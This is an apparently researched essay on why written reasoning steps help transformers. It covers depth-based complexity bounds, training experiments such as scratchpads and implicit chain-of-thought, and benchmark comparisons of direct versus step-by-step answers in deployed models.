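For some problems, theorists can calculate a length that a network's layers are certainly enough for. Merrill and Sabharwal did this in their work on transformers whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input. Their method for the five cups combines neighbouring shuffles in pairs, so doubling the list costs only one more round. If the layers need not be identical, each round takes four layers and the rest of the procedure takes five:

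layers needed for n shuffles = 4 × ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5

The brackets mean "round up". For finding out whether a route exists on a map of one-way streets with n points, the number is 2 × ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 18. These formulas give the following lengths for networks of realistic depth:

| Layers | Shuffles of five cups | Points on the map |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 32 | 32 |
| 32 | 64 | 128 |
| 64 | 16,384 | about 8.4 million |
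| 80 | 262,144 | about 2.1 billion |

Merrill and Sabharwal give slightly higher figures for the cups, 107 shuffles with 32 layers and 440,000 with 80, because they do not round up to whole rounds. With 80 layers, the list could fill a context window of 256,000 tokens. The figures for the map are based on depth alone, but the method also needs n³ blank tokens for n points, which is already about two million for 128 points.

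The table gives lengths that are possible with some choice of weights, and a cleverer method might handle longer ones. If a 32-layer model gets the cups wrong after ten shuffles, the cause must be its weights or how it used them, not the number of layers.

Training can find such weights, at least in small networks built for the purpose. Merrill and Sabharwal trained networks of 6 to 24 layers on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 shuffles each, using only the 60 shuffles that amount to an even number of swaps, which are just as hard to track. For each depth they recorded the longest list on which the best network was still at least 95% accurate. The results fit this line well (r² = 0.93):

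layers = 4.8 × log₂ n − 15.8

According to this line, six layers are enough for about 23 shuffles and 24 layers for about 310. The hand-built method guarantees only 16 shuffles with 24 layers. Width helped much less than depth. In six-layer networks, doubling the width added only about seven shuffles, whereas adding about five layers doubled the number of shuffles.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, found a similar relation for the task of following a trail of k pointers through a prompt. They proved that a number of layers proportional to log k is enough, and that an efficient network needs that many if a standard conjecture about parallel computing holds. The networks they trained showed the same threshold.

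These savings exist only if the steps can be combined before the starting point is known, as two shuffles combine into one wherever the cups stand. Nobody knows how to shorten the work this way for the hardest problems in P, such as working out the output of a large circuit of logic gates, and most theorists believe it can't be done. On these problems the network has to go through the steps more or less one by one, so twice as many layers allow only about twice as many steps. A 32-layer network with eight such steps to do would have at most four layers for each, since it may also need some to read the question. Whether that is enough depends on the method the network has learned.

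The number of layers may also stop being fixed. Sheffield and colleagues mention reports that GPT-6 Astra may be a looped transformer, which applies the same layers repeatedly. For the cups, doubling the depth from 32 to 64 layers raises the guaranteed length from 64 shuffles to 16,384.

### Why GSM8K is not really "P-complete"

Premise 2 requires the failed question to belong to a class of problems that a single pass cannot solve. Kurtulush calls GSM8K "P-complete", which would make it one of the hardest problems in P. A problem in P is P-complete if a program with very little memory can translate every other problem in P into it. If a fixed-depth transformer could solve one such problem at every input length, TC0 would equal P.

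However, this definition applies to problems with inputs of unlimited length. GSM8K is a finite set of short questions, so a fixed circuit could store all the answers. The label can only apply to a hypothetical extension of GSM8K in which the questions grow longer without limit.

Even then, a long chain of dependent steps is not enough to make a problem P-complete. Tracking the five cups involves such a chain, but the problem is only in NC1. The cafeteria problem, with its 23 apples, 20 used and 6 bought, is a sum, and TC0 circuits can add up any number of terms. Steps that mix multiplication with addition or subtraction can often be combined too. "Double it and add 3" followed by "triple it and subtract 1" is the same as "multiply by 6 and add 8". If every step adds, subtracts or multiplies by a number given in the story, a network can merge the steps in pairs, as it can with the shuffles.

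Reusing intermediate results makes a calculation harder. Merrill and Sabharwal note that evaluating a logical formula, in which each intermediate result is used only once, is among the hardest problems in NC1. Evaluating a circuit, in which a result can feed into many later steps, is P-complete. An infinite collection of word problems describing arbitrary circuits would also be P-complete, but those problems would not look much like ordinary arithmetic word problems.

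Kurtulush presents these labels as a rough heuristic and checked them with a second language model, Gemma-2-27B, which sorted 964 questions from five test sets by the type of calculation they need. Overall agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.293, below the target of 0.7 that Kurtulush had set in advance. On GSM8K alone, the two sets of labels matched on 96% of the questions. The shared label means only that a question chains several operations together, and a chain of at most eight operations is not evidence of P-completeness.

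The classification might still be useful if it separated questions with many dependent steps from questions with few. But the number of steps is a better measure of that than a complexity class, and using it avoids implying that anyone has proved GSM8K impossible to solve in one pass.

### Three meanings of "cannot"

The conclusion that a model could not have answered directly can mean three things:

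- **No weights could.** A network of this size and design cannot solve such problems in one pass under any setting of its weights.
- **No light fine-tuning would.** Some weights would work, but they are too far from the model's own for a little further training, or a better-worded request for a direct answer, to produce them.
- **These weights do not, as prompted.** The model gives wrong answers to the prompt it received.

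If no setting of the weights would let the model do the task, no light fine-tuning would help, and if no light fine-tuning or rewording would help, the model fails as prompted. Neither implication works in reverse. The claims must be about new problems of a given kind and size, because fine-tuning a model to answer "4" to the juggler question would not show that it can halve a number twice.

The expressivity theorems are about what a model could do with any possible weights. The elicitability test in the Codex paper is about whether light fine-tuning, among other things, would get the model to succeed. A wrong answer shows only that the model failed with its current weights and that prompt. The computation account can hold even if the theorems don't apply. If a 32-layer model has never learned a way to track the cups in one pass, and would need enormous amounts of training to learn one, then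 written steps still give it serial computation that its single pass does not perform. The model would be limited by what it has learned, even though its architecture allows more.

Theory gives reasons to expect such cases. Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, studied a task that mixes information in the prompt with knowledge in the weights. In their everyday example, a model is told that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, then asked what day John plays. To answer, it must know that a quarterback plays football. In the formal task, the network alternately applies k rearrangements of N items given in the prompt and k hidden ones it must learn from examples.

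A transformer with log₂ k + 1 layers can represent the solution, so four layers are enough for k = 8, but the solution can be hard to learn. Wang and colleagues considered learners that receive only averages over the data, with limited accuracy. These are a standard stand-in for gradient descent, the usual method of training networks. If every training example has the full k stages, such a learner needs either a number of averages or a degree of accuracy that grows exponentially with k. By the usual conversion, this means exponentially many examples or an exponentially long training run. Intuitively, a learner that has found only a few of the hidden rearrangements still gets answers that look random, so the errors give it almost no guidance.

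The difficulty disappears if the training data also include easier problems, with one, two, four and more stages. The number of examples gradient descent needs then grows only polynomially with N and k, whether the problems come in order of difficulty or mixed together. In the experiment with the five cups, Merrill and Sabharwal gave their networks the correct arrangement after every shuffle in the list, so the networks learned from short lists as well as long ones, which may be part of why the training worked.

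*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) points out that lower bounds like this one usually show only that some function in a large class is hard to learn, not how hard any particular function is. Recent proofs about the odd-or-even problem are an exception. Nobody has proved whether a model trained on ordinary text will learn to solve word problems in one pass, and the answer may depend on how many short problems the text contained with answers but no working.

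Brösamle and Eckstein note that transformers are hard to train on problems like the cups, so trained networks are probably less capable than their positive result suggests.

### Using the theorems to make predictions

Someone who accepts all these objections can still use the theorems as an explanation. Kurtulush does so, treating the bound from Chen, Peng and Wu as "conceptual motivation" for experiments. If a single pass does too little serial computation, direct answers should get worse as the number of dependent steps grows, while answers with written steps should get worse much more slowly. Written steps should make little difference on questions that need no long calculation. Kurtulush also predicted that they would make answers to such questions worse, but that prediction was wrong.

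The asymptotic setting is also closer to practice when inputs are long. Sanford and colleagues defend it by citing the sharp growth in context lengths in recent years, and Sheffield and colleagues find that model depth has grown only slowly. A model tracking changes through hundreds of pages is closer to the theorems' setting than one halving 16 twice.

Different theorems can also make different predictions. Brösamle and Eckstein trained small transformers to solve Sudokus by writing out a systematic search, and the models failed once the text passed a certain length. Earlier theorems need more bits per number as the text grows, which suggests that higher precision would help, while Brösamle and Eckstein's own theorem suggests using a larger network. Going from 16 to 32 bits had almost no effect, but larger networks clearly did better on long texts.

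A decline in accuracy with the number of steps is weak evidence by itself. If a model had an 80% chance of getting each step right, it would solve 64% of two-step problems and 17% of eight-step problems, even if it had more than enough layers. If the cause is a shortage of depth, adding layers should increase the number of steps at which direct answers start to fail, and adding only width should increase it much less. The small networks trained on the cups behaved this way. This is hard to test in full-size models because larger ones usually have more layers, more width and different training. Kurtulush tested only three models from two families and does not claim that the bound can predict their accuracy.

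## Training experiments: learning to answer at once against learning to write steps

If a model can already answer in one pass, answer-only fine-tuning should quickly bring that ability out, because every update makes the right answer more probable. The argument is stronger for a network trained from random weights, which has no habits from ordinary text that could interfere. If such a network still fails after millions of examples, withheld effort is an unlikely explanation.

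That leaves two possible causes. The network may have too few layers for the task, or it may have enough layers but training didn't find the right weights. The experiments from 2021 to 2024 used networks that are small by current standards, and the early results are mostly consistent with either cause.

### Scratchpads and bare answers

In their 2021 scratchpad experiments, Nye and colleagues fine-tuned models of 2 million to 1 billion parameters on 100,000 sums of numbers with up to eight digits. Some models learned from sums with full working, others from sums with only the answer. Above a certain size, the models that wrote out the working could add, but the answer-only models could not, even at a billion parameters, and they failed completely on nine- and ten-digit numbers.

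The training was short, with 5,000 updates of 32 sums each, or about one and a half passes through the data. The models also wrote the leading digit first, and that digit can depend on a carry from the far end of the sum, as in 99,999 + 1. An answer-only model therefore had to work out every carry before it wrote anything. A fixed-depth circuit can easily do addition, so no theorem explains the failure. But the result counts against the idea that these models could already add in one pass and needed only a little training to start doing so.

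Nye and colleagues also asked a model with 137 billion parameters to predict what short Python programs return, such as one that doubles the number 8 twice in a loop. With three examples in the prompt and no further training, the model got 11% right when it answered directly and 26.5% when it first wrote down the variables after every line. Fine-tuning on 400 programs raised these figures to 20% and 41.5%. The model fine-tuned to answer directly therefore did worse than the model that wrote down the variables without fine-tuning, although the latter was scored slightly more leniently.

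Models need data to learn to write useful steps, and with too little data a scratchpad model can solve fewer tasks than one that answers directly. On programs written by people, with only 374 training tasks, the direct model solved 10.3% of the test tasks and the scratchpad model solved 5.1%. A task counted as solved only if the model was right on all three test inputs. The scratchpad model was right on slightly more individual inputs, 24.6% compared with 22.0%. When Nye and colleagues added 17,000 programs that the model had generated, the scratchpad model rose to 17.3% of tasks and the direct model fell to 5.1%.

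Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of math word problems, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model on the set's 7,500 training problems. The model solved 20.6% of the test problems when trained to write full solutions, and 5.2% when trained to give only the final answer.

Part of that gap has causes other than depth. Cobbe and colleagues trained their models to mark each calculation in a solution, and a calculator filled in the results at test time. A model that gives only a final answer can't use the calculator. Also, 7,500 final answers without worked steps give a model little data for learning arithmetic.

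### Small networks trained from scratch

Feng and colleagues avoided the complications of pre-training by starting from random weights. Two of their four tasks were evaluating expressions with four to six operators and solving systems of three to five linear equations. Both used modular arithmetic so that every number was a single token. The other two tasks were finding the longest rising sequence in a list and finding the edits with the lowest total penalty that turn one string into another. Each training set held a million problems, and the networks went through it 100 times.

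Three-layer networks that wrote out their steps had almost perfect accuracy on every task, even when the steps ran to about 500 tokens. Answer-only networks with three, four and five layers mostly stayed below 60%. More layers usually raised their accuracy and longer inputs lowered it sharply, as the computation account predicts. The networks that wrote steps also learned something like a general method. After training on expressions with up to 15 operators, they still did well on expressions with 16 to 18.

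A system of five equations with its working gives a network about 500 tokens to learn from, while the same system without the working gives it only the answer. The written steps therefore supplied more information during training as well as more computation when the network answered.

Li and colleagues designed their experiment with this objection in mind. They trained networks of various depths on three tasks that probably need many steps in sequence:

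- **Permutation composition**, which is the problem of the five cups.
- **Iterated squaring.** Square a number, keep the remainder after dividing by a prime, and repeat. Starting from 3 with the prime 7, the results are 2, 4, 2 and so on.
- **Circuit evaluation.** Given a list of logic gates and what feeds each of them, find the output of the last gate.

The control task, which a network can do in parallel, was to add up a list of numbers and take the remainder after division by 7.

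Every network trained for up to a million updates, with 64 fresh problems per update, under one of three regimes. In the first, the network learned from final answers only. In the second, it learned to write the intermediate results and read them back. In the third, which Li and colleagues call "hint", it got the same intermediate results as labels but never read them back. For the cups, it had to output the arrangement after each shuffle at that shuffle's position, all in a single pass. The hints therefore carried the information in the steps without adding serial depth.

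Hints always worked better than bare answers, but writing the steps worked better than hints on all three serial tasks, by a wide margin in shallow networks. Networks that did not write the steps mostly placed about 20% of the cups correctly, the rate expected from guessing among five cups. A single-layer network could do iterated squaring if it wrote the steps. On the control task, shallow networks with hints did well at moderate lengths. Li and colleagues concede that their version of iterated squaring does not quite meet the conditions under which cryptographers believe it has no shortcut.

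Of the early experiments, this one gives the best evidence for added computation, because it shows that extra labels alone do not explain the advantage. But reading the steps back also makes each thing the network has to learn much simpler, which could explain the advantage as well as the added depth could. A network that reads back the ninth arrangement can find the tenth by applying one shuffle. A network with hints has the same label for the tenth arrangement, but must learn it as a function of ten shuffles.

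The networks that Merrill and Sabharwal trained on the cups also learned from hints of this kind, but six layers were enough for about 23 shuffles. One possible reason for the different result is that Li and colleagues spelled out each shuffle in seven tokens, so their networks first had to piece the shuffle together. Near-chance accuracy in one training set-up therefore does not show that the depth was too small.

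### Removing the working a little at a time

The main counter-evidence comes from a different kind of training, implicit chain-of-thought, in which a network sees written steps while it learns but must eventually answer without them. An early version, in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), trained an additional network to predict the internal vectors of a "teacher" that wrote out its steps. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) described a simpler method that worked better.

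Take 12 × 34. The model first learns to write the two partial products, 48 and 360, and then the answer, 408. (It writes all numbers backwards, units first, which makes carrying easier.) Once it can do this, the experimenters delete the first token of the working and train it further, then the second token, and so on, until the answer follows directly on the question. If x is the question, z₁ to z_m are the tokens of the working and y is the answer, then after the first s tokens have gone, the training minimises

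−log P(z_{s+1}, …, z_m, y | x)

Training removed eight tokens of the working on each pass through the data. The working for two nine-digit numbers takes 246 tokens, so it disappears after about 31 passes.

The network was GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 12 layers and 117 million parameters. For each size of problem it had 808,000 training examples. These are its scores on new problems:

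| Digits | Writes the working | Trained on answers only | Working gradually removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 100% | 29% | 100% |
| 5 × 5 | 100% | 1% | 95% |
| 7 × 7 | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| 9 × 9 | 100% | 0% | 99% |

The last two columns compare the same 12-layer network, answering in the same way, with only the training changed. The answer-only network therefore had enough layers to solve the problem on nine-digit numbers, but training on answers did not produce weights that solve it.

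Even when the network answers "at once", it makes 19 passes on a 9 × 9 problem, because the answer is 19 tokens long and the network reads each digit back before it writes the next. At 12 layers per pass, that is 228 layers of serial computation, compared with 3,180 over the 265 passes it makes when it also writes the working. The result shows that the network could do without most of the serial computation in its written steps, but not that a single pass was enough.

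Twelve layers can replace 246 tokens of working partly because the calculation needs fewer sequential steps than that length suggests. The nine partial products do not depend on one another, but a written solution has to list them one after another. Xu and Sato (2026) generalize this in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*. Their construction for written steps needs as many steps as the calculation has operations, whereas a network that loops over its internal vectors needs only as many rounds as the longest chain of dependent operations.

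Answers to GSM8K problems are typically two tokens long, so the qualification hardly matters there. Deng and colleagues trained four models on an enlarged set of 378,000 problems:

| Model | Writes the steps | Trained on answers only | Steps gradually removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 41% | 13% | 30% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 44% | 17% | 35% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 74% | 28% | 31% |
| Mistral 7B | 68% | 38% | 51% |

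GPT-2 Small has about a fiftieth of the parameters of the model that Cobbe and colleagues trained, but it had fifty times as many problems to learn from. It reached 13% when trained on answers alone, compared with 5.2% for the larger model, so the older figure was not the limit for direct answers. Gradually removing the written steps during training closed 17 points of the 28-point gap between answering directly and writing steps for GPT-2 Small, and 13 of 30 for Mistral, but only 3 of 46 for Phi-3. The sizeable gaps that remained may come from too little depth or from incomplete learning.

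The method is fragile. Deng and colleagues had to reset the optimiser, the part of the training program that keeps a running record of recent updates, each time they removed more tokens. Deleting the working from the end instead of the beginning gave much worse results. On 7 × 7 problems, removing 16 tokens per pass instead of 8 made training fail.

In an older experiment, Nye and colleagues took models that could already add with a scratchpad and trained them further on answers alone. They found no significant benefit over training on answers alone from the start, and concluded that the extra information in the steps did not seem solely responsible for the scratchpad's advantage. But they removed all the steps at once. If removing steps moderately fast can ruin training, removing them all at once may well ruin it too, so their result is weak evidence about whether the models could have learned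 to add in a single pass.

### Why training on answers misses the solution

These results point to a third explanation besides added computation and withheld effort. According to this *learnability account*, written steps make a function easier to learn, even when a model with the right weights could compute it in a single pass.

This can happen, for example, when a learner must predict whether a lamp is lit from the positions of 20 switches. The lamp lights when an odd number of eight particular switches are on, but the learner is not told which eight. A counting circuit of fixed depth can easily predict the lamp once the eight are identified, but identifying them is hard. There are 125,970 possible sets of eight, and a learner that has found seven of the right switches still predicts no better than chance, because the eighth can always reverse the answer.

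Now suppose each example also shows the working. The first line states whether an odd number of the first two hidden switches are on, the second does the same for the first three, and so on until the seventh covers all eight. Each line combines two values that the learner can already see. The learner can therefore replace one hopeless search with seven small ones, which range from 190 possible pairs for the first line to 325 for the seventh.

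Noam Wies, Yoav Levine and Amnon Shashua proved in 2022 that intermediate results can make problems of this kind learnable in a reasonable time when answers alone do not. In 2024 Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki proved a sharper version for a one-layer transformer. Gradient-based training needs a very large number of updates to solve the problem without intermediate labels, but only one update when it has those labels and the correct earlier values are supplied during training. The steps help this much even though the lamp problem needs little serial depth.

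Multiplication resembles the switches in that a digit of the answer can depend on many digits of the input. The units digit of a product depends on a single pair of digits, but in a product of two nine-digit numbers, the ninth digit from the right depends on nine pairs directly and on another 36 through the carries. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) examined the internals of a network trained with implicit chain of thought and found that it had learned to bring the right distant digits together. The paper attributes the usual difficulty to standard training, gradient descent on next-token prediction, which does not push a network towards these connections. It also gives an example in which adding the right inductive bias to the training overcomes the problem.

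A dissenting paper, *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026), argues that the long-range dependencies in multiplication are an artefact of writing numbers in a line. If one number is written along the side of a grid and the other along the top, each cell needs only local information, and a network with 321 parameters can multiply them. The network applies its local rule repeatedly, so it too relies on many steps in sequence. The paper is evidence that multiplication does not need a large network, but weaker evidence about how many layers it needs.

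Models can also learn multi-digit multiplication without written working. Deng and colleagues cite two projects that did this. One reached 90% on 5 × 5-digit problems with a 2-billion-parameter model, and the other taught GPT-2 Small to multiply numbers of up to 14 digits. Both trained on a mix of shorter and longer problems, which is consistent with the proof by Wang and colleagues that mixing easy and hard problems can make a many-stage task learnable. Written working and shorter problems both give the network partial results to learn from.

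Later methods replace the written steps with internal vectors that the network feeds back to itself. One of them, Coconut, trains the network only on whether the final answer is right. *SIM-CoT* (2025) adds a training signal for every hidden step and reports more stable training. This improvement fits the learnability account, but it does not show that one pass suffices, because these networks still run extra rounds before they answer. Zhou and Lu (2026), in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, conjecture that the same difficulty will affect networks that compress many steps into each written token, because next-token training gives no guidance on the steps in between. They have no experiment to support this yet.

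### Telling the three accounts apart

The accounts differ in what they predict for a task where a model fails directly and succeeds with steps:

| Account | Training on answers only | Training with steps, then removing them | Adding layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld effort | A little is enough | Unnecessary | Unnecessary |
| Learnability | Often fails | Can succeed in the same network | Not enough without better training |
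| Computation | Fails once the problem has too many dependent steps | Fails at the same point | Moves that point |

The multiplication results up to nine digits and the results from networks that learned from a mixture of short and long problems fit the second row. The advantage of written steps over hints fits the third row better, as does Merrill and Sabharwal's finding that deeper networks could track more shuffles. The GSM8K results probably fit both rows, since gradual removal recovered only part of the loss.

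Very little in these experiments supports the withheld-effort account. The learnability account is sometimes confused with it because both say that the network had enough layers, but only the withheld-effort account says that the weights already contained the ability. If GPT-2 Small had already been able to multiply nine-digit numbers, training on 808,000 correct products should have brought that ability out, but accuracy stayed at zero. The ability appeared only after a procedure in which removing the written working alone took about 31 passes through those products, or about 25 million worked examples. That looks like teaching a new skill rather than drawing out an existing one.

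The evidence on word problems is more mixed. Mistral 7B reached 38% on GSM8K after answer-only training, while Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, scored 13.8% without it in Kurtulush's test. The comparison is rough because the models and conditions differ. Some of the difference may come from training bringing out an ability the model already had, and some from new learning on 378,000 problems. Measuring accuracy after different numbers of training examples would help to separate the two, because an existing ability should show up after a few hundred.

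Repeating the gradual removal of written steps in networks with different numbers of layers could separate learning from depth, by showing whether the point of failure moves. Deng and colleagues used only GPT-2 Small for multiplication. On 11 × 11-digit problems, it stayed above 70% accuracy with some of the steps removed but failed when all of them were. They attributed this failure to the model's capacity. But in two of their 9 × 9-digit runs that differed only in random seed, one network ended up able to multiply and the other did not, so the 11-digit failure may also have been a failure of training.

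## Tests of deployed models with and without written steps

The simplest way to test the accounts is to compare a finished model's answers with and without written steps, with no further training. The models in these tests learned from ordinary text and then from instructions, so the results are more relevant to the juggler question than results from small networks built for one task.

The computation account predicts that written steps help mainly on tasks with many steps that depend on earlier ones, and that as the number of steps grows, direct answers become less accurate while answers with written steps stay accurate. The learnability account predicts much the same, because a model that never learned to do long calculations in one pass will also fail on the long ones. The withheld-effort account makes a less definite prediction, but if "think step by step" works as a request to try harder,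 it should help wherever the model has room to improve, on history questions as much as on arithmetic.

### Gains on different kinds of task

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared answers with and without written steps on the same model and dataset. Across 1,218 comparisons, written steps raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy rose only from 56.1% to 56.8%.

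Published comparisons may be a skewed sample, so Sprague and colleagues also ran their own tests on 20 datasets with 14 models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These are the averages over all the models:

| Type of question | Direct | With steps | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 74.8% | 75.7% | 0.9 |
| Everyday reasoning in ordinary language | 58.3% | 60.3% | 2.0 |
| Knowledge | 73.3% | 77.5% | 4.2 |
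| Symbolic | 45.2% | 56.1% | 10.9 |
| Mathematics | 22.6% | 50.2% | 27.6 |

Even the small gain on knowledge questions seems to come largely from calculation. Much of that gain is on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, including mathematics, physics and law. Sprague and colleagues sorted the MMLU questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response. Questions with an equals sign accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain. The sign is a crude marker, but it appears when a question calls for a calculation or the model does one.

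This fits the first prediction, with the reservation that a symbolic question need not have many dependent steps. "Symbolic" here means that a question translates naturally into a formal system, so 12 × 4 counts even though it is a single multiplication. The questions in the MuSiQue dataset each chain several facts together, yet written steps brought no overall improvement on them.

Sprague and colleagues also separated planning a solution from carrying it out. They had models write the plan as a program. For the juggler question, this could be three lines of Python that set the number of balls to 16, halve it to get the number of golf balls, and halve that to get the number of blue ones. They then compared three ways of getting the answer: the model answered at once, the model worked through the program step by step, or a Python interpreter ran the program.

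On many datasets and models, writing a plan before answering did not fix most of the problem with direct answers, as it should have if the models had failed because they had not worked out what to do. The models needed to work through the steps to do well, and running the program in an interpreter usually worked better still. Writing the program already gives the network many extra passes, but the program contains no intermediate results, such as the 8 golf balls. The models failed mostly because they could not carry out the steps without writing down the results, which fits both the computation and the learnability accounts. Someone who favours the withheld-effort account can still reply that a model asked for a number straight after its plan may be guessing there too.

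### Accuracy as the number of steps grows

Testing the second prediction requires counting the steps in each question. Kurtulush counted them for three of five standard tests, using three open models from 2024. The five tests were GSM8K, MATH (competition problems), MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and HumanEval (164 programming tasks).

For a direct answer, a model could write at most 32 tokens, or 64 on MATH and 256 on HumanEval. With written steps it could use 2,048. Kurtulush registered the hypotheses publicly in May 2026, before most of the data came in, but had already seen how the smaller Qwen model scored on GSM8K and MMLU. Each cell below gives the accuracy of direct answers, then the accuracy with steps:

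| Test | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 23.1% → 91.1% | 13.8% → 73.6% | 39.9% → 93.8% |
| MATH | 16.8% → 84.3% | 4.7% → 63.3% | 31.9% → 87.3% |
| MMLU | 74.1% → 78.7% | 68.8% → 71.3% | 82.0% → 84.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | 90.5% → 90.5% | 82.2% → 85.5% | 94.5% → 95.2% |
| HumanEval | 74.4% → 45.7% | 51.8% → 61.0% | 62.2% → 85.4% |

Written steps added 54 to 68 points on the two mathematics sets, but only 0 to 4.6 points on MMLU and ARC-Challenge. All three models did slightly better with steps on MMLU, contrary to the registered hypothesis that direct answers would do at least as well. An early draft had reported that steps greatly lowered scores on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, because the scoring script took the first stand-alone letter from A to D as the model's answer. When a model discussed the options in order, the script therefore recorded its answer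 as A.

Kurtulush then grouped the GSM8K problems by the number of calculations in the reference solution. The larger Qwen model scored as follows:

| Calculations | Problems | Direct | With steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 54.2% | 97.9% |
| 2–3 | 444 | 53.8% | 94.8% |
| 4–6 | 294 | 18.0% | 91.5% |
| 7 or more | 14 | 7.1% | 92.9% |

Direct accuracy falls sharply, while accuracy with steps changes little. The last row covers 14 problems, so its 7.1% is one correct answer, but the two middle rows contain enough problems to trust.

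A constant chance of error at each step would not produce this pattern. If the model got one calculation right 54% of the time, it should solve about 29% of two-step problems and 16% of three-step ones. With only 48 one-step problems, the true rate could be as high as 67%, but even that rate would give only 45% on two-step problems. The model solved 53.8% of the problems with two or three steps, and its accuracy fell sharply on longer ones, roughly as expected if three steps fit into a direct answer and five do not.

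The first row is harder to explain by limited depth. Written steps added 44 points on problems with a single calculation, and a 64-layer network should have enough layers for one calculation. The count of calculations may be too low, since Cobbe and colleagues intended every GSM8K problem to take at least two steps. If the count is right, much of the gap on easy problems must have another cause, such as the unfamiliar demand for a bare number. Instruction training teaches these models to write out their work, which the 32-token limit prevents.

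On MATH, where Kurtulush used the number of equations as the measure, direct accuracy declined more smoothly, from 45.5% to 31.0%, 21.7% and 15.4% across the same four groups, while accuracy with written steps stayed between 82% and 89%. The models also wrote more on problems with more equations, averaging 558 tokens in the first group and 839 in the last.

The paper reports a similar decline on HumanEval, but those figures seem to come from a scoring error, so they don't strengthen the case. Averaging the groups, weighted by their number of tasks, gives the larger Qwen model a direct score of 15.9%. Kurtulush had withdrawn that same score after finding that stray markers in the output made working programs crash. The corrected score is 62.2%.

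HumanEval also produced the only large loss from written steps, 28.7 points for the smaller Qwen model, which Kurtulush doesn't explain. The benchmark provides little evidence about single passes either way, because a function takes many tokens to write. It compares writing code immediately with explaining it first.

To check whether the models had memorised GSM8K, Kurtulush repeated the test on GSM-Symbolic, which keeps the structure of the problems but changes the names and numbers. The gains from written steps were 65.4, 65.4 and 59.8 points, compared with 68.0, 59.9 and 53.9 on the original problems. Kurtulush concludes that the effect is architectural and does not come from memorised answers. The results support the claim about memorisation, although the larger Qwen model's direct accuracy fell from 39.9% to 30.4%, so it may have remembered some answers. They do not support the claim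 that the effect is architectural, because the gains would also persist if the models had never learned to calculate in one pass, or if they could do so but did not.

The work is also limited by having one author and covering only three small, two-year-old models. The high direct scores on MMLU and ARC-Challenge may come from test questions in the training data or from clues in the wording, and they leave little room for written steps to help. The lack of a gain is therefore weak evidence that those tests require little depth. Most importantly, the two conditions differ both in how much the model computes and in what text it can read back, and Kurtulush acknowledges that the design cannot separate these.

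### What models manage without writing steps

Stronger models do well on some demanding tests with their extended reasoning turned off. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) compared models with and without extended reasoning on an official 77-question version of the American law school admission test. GPT-5 scored 93.5% without it and 98.7% with it, and Claude Opus 4 scored 90.9% and 98.7%.

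On a larger set of questions, GPT-5 gained 3.4 points and Claude Opus 4 gained 2.5. Almost all of Claude's gain came from the logical reasoning questions (3.9 points, compared with 0.2 on reading comprehension), as the work of Sprague and colleagues would suggest. GPT-5 gained 3.8 points on logical reasoning and 2.7 on reading comprehension. A model can still write some working in its visible answer when extended reasoning is off, so the scores from that setting may overstate how well the models do when they answer directly.

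Hagendorff and Fabi (2025) devised a stricter test in *Beyond Chains of Thought*. For example, they tell the model to respond in Italian if 4 + 7 is greater than 2 + 5, and in English if 2 + 5 is greater, and then ask an unrelated question. The model can show its solution only through the language of its reply, so it has to compare the sums before it writes the first word.

Across 4,000 such items, which also covered cause and effect, spatial layouts and other people's beliefs, GPT-4.5 scored highest of 18 models, at 74.7%. Llama 3.1 405B reached 65.6%. Smaller models generally did worse, and the weakest, Llama 4 Scout, scored 11.5%. Choosing between the two languages by coin toss would give a score of 50%, so Llama 4 Scout must have kept to English most of the time, and a low score on this test can reflect that habit instead of an inability to work out the answer.

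A high score can also mislead, because the correct language was never English and a model that always switched languages would get a perfect score. Hagendorff and Fabi therefore reversed a smaller set of items so that English was correct. The models averaged 86.5% on these, so indiscriminate switching is unlikely to explain the results in general. The researchers still could not rule out shortcuts in every case. GPT-4o mini scored only 39.9% on the main test but averaged 85.8% on a separate series of increasingly hard sums, where they suspect it relied on the wording.

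How well models answer without written steps depends heavily on the problem. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) tested reasoning models of 7 to 32 billion parameters by making them answer before they had written anything. On grade-school problems in well-resourced languages such as French and Chinese, they were right about a fifth of the time. On AIME competition problems, this ability was largely undetectable. The paper infers from the easier problems that written reasoning mainly brings out an answer that the model has already computed. That may be true of the fifth of problems that the models answered correctly without writing, but it cannot be true of problems they solve only after writing at length.

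Any such figure is a lower bound, because the way a prompt is presented can make a model's direct answers less accurate. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) tested the effect of entering the whole prompt twice. Without step-by-step reasoning, this clearly improved results in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test and clearly worsened them in none. On one custom task, NameIndex, it raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21.33% to 97.33%.

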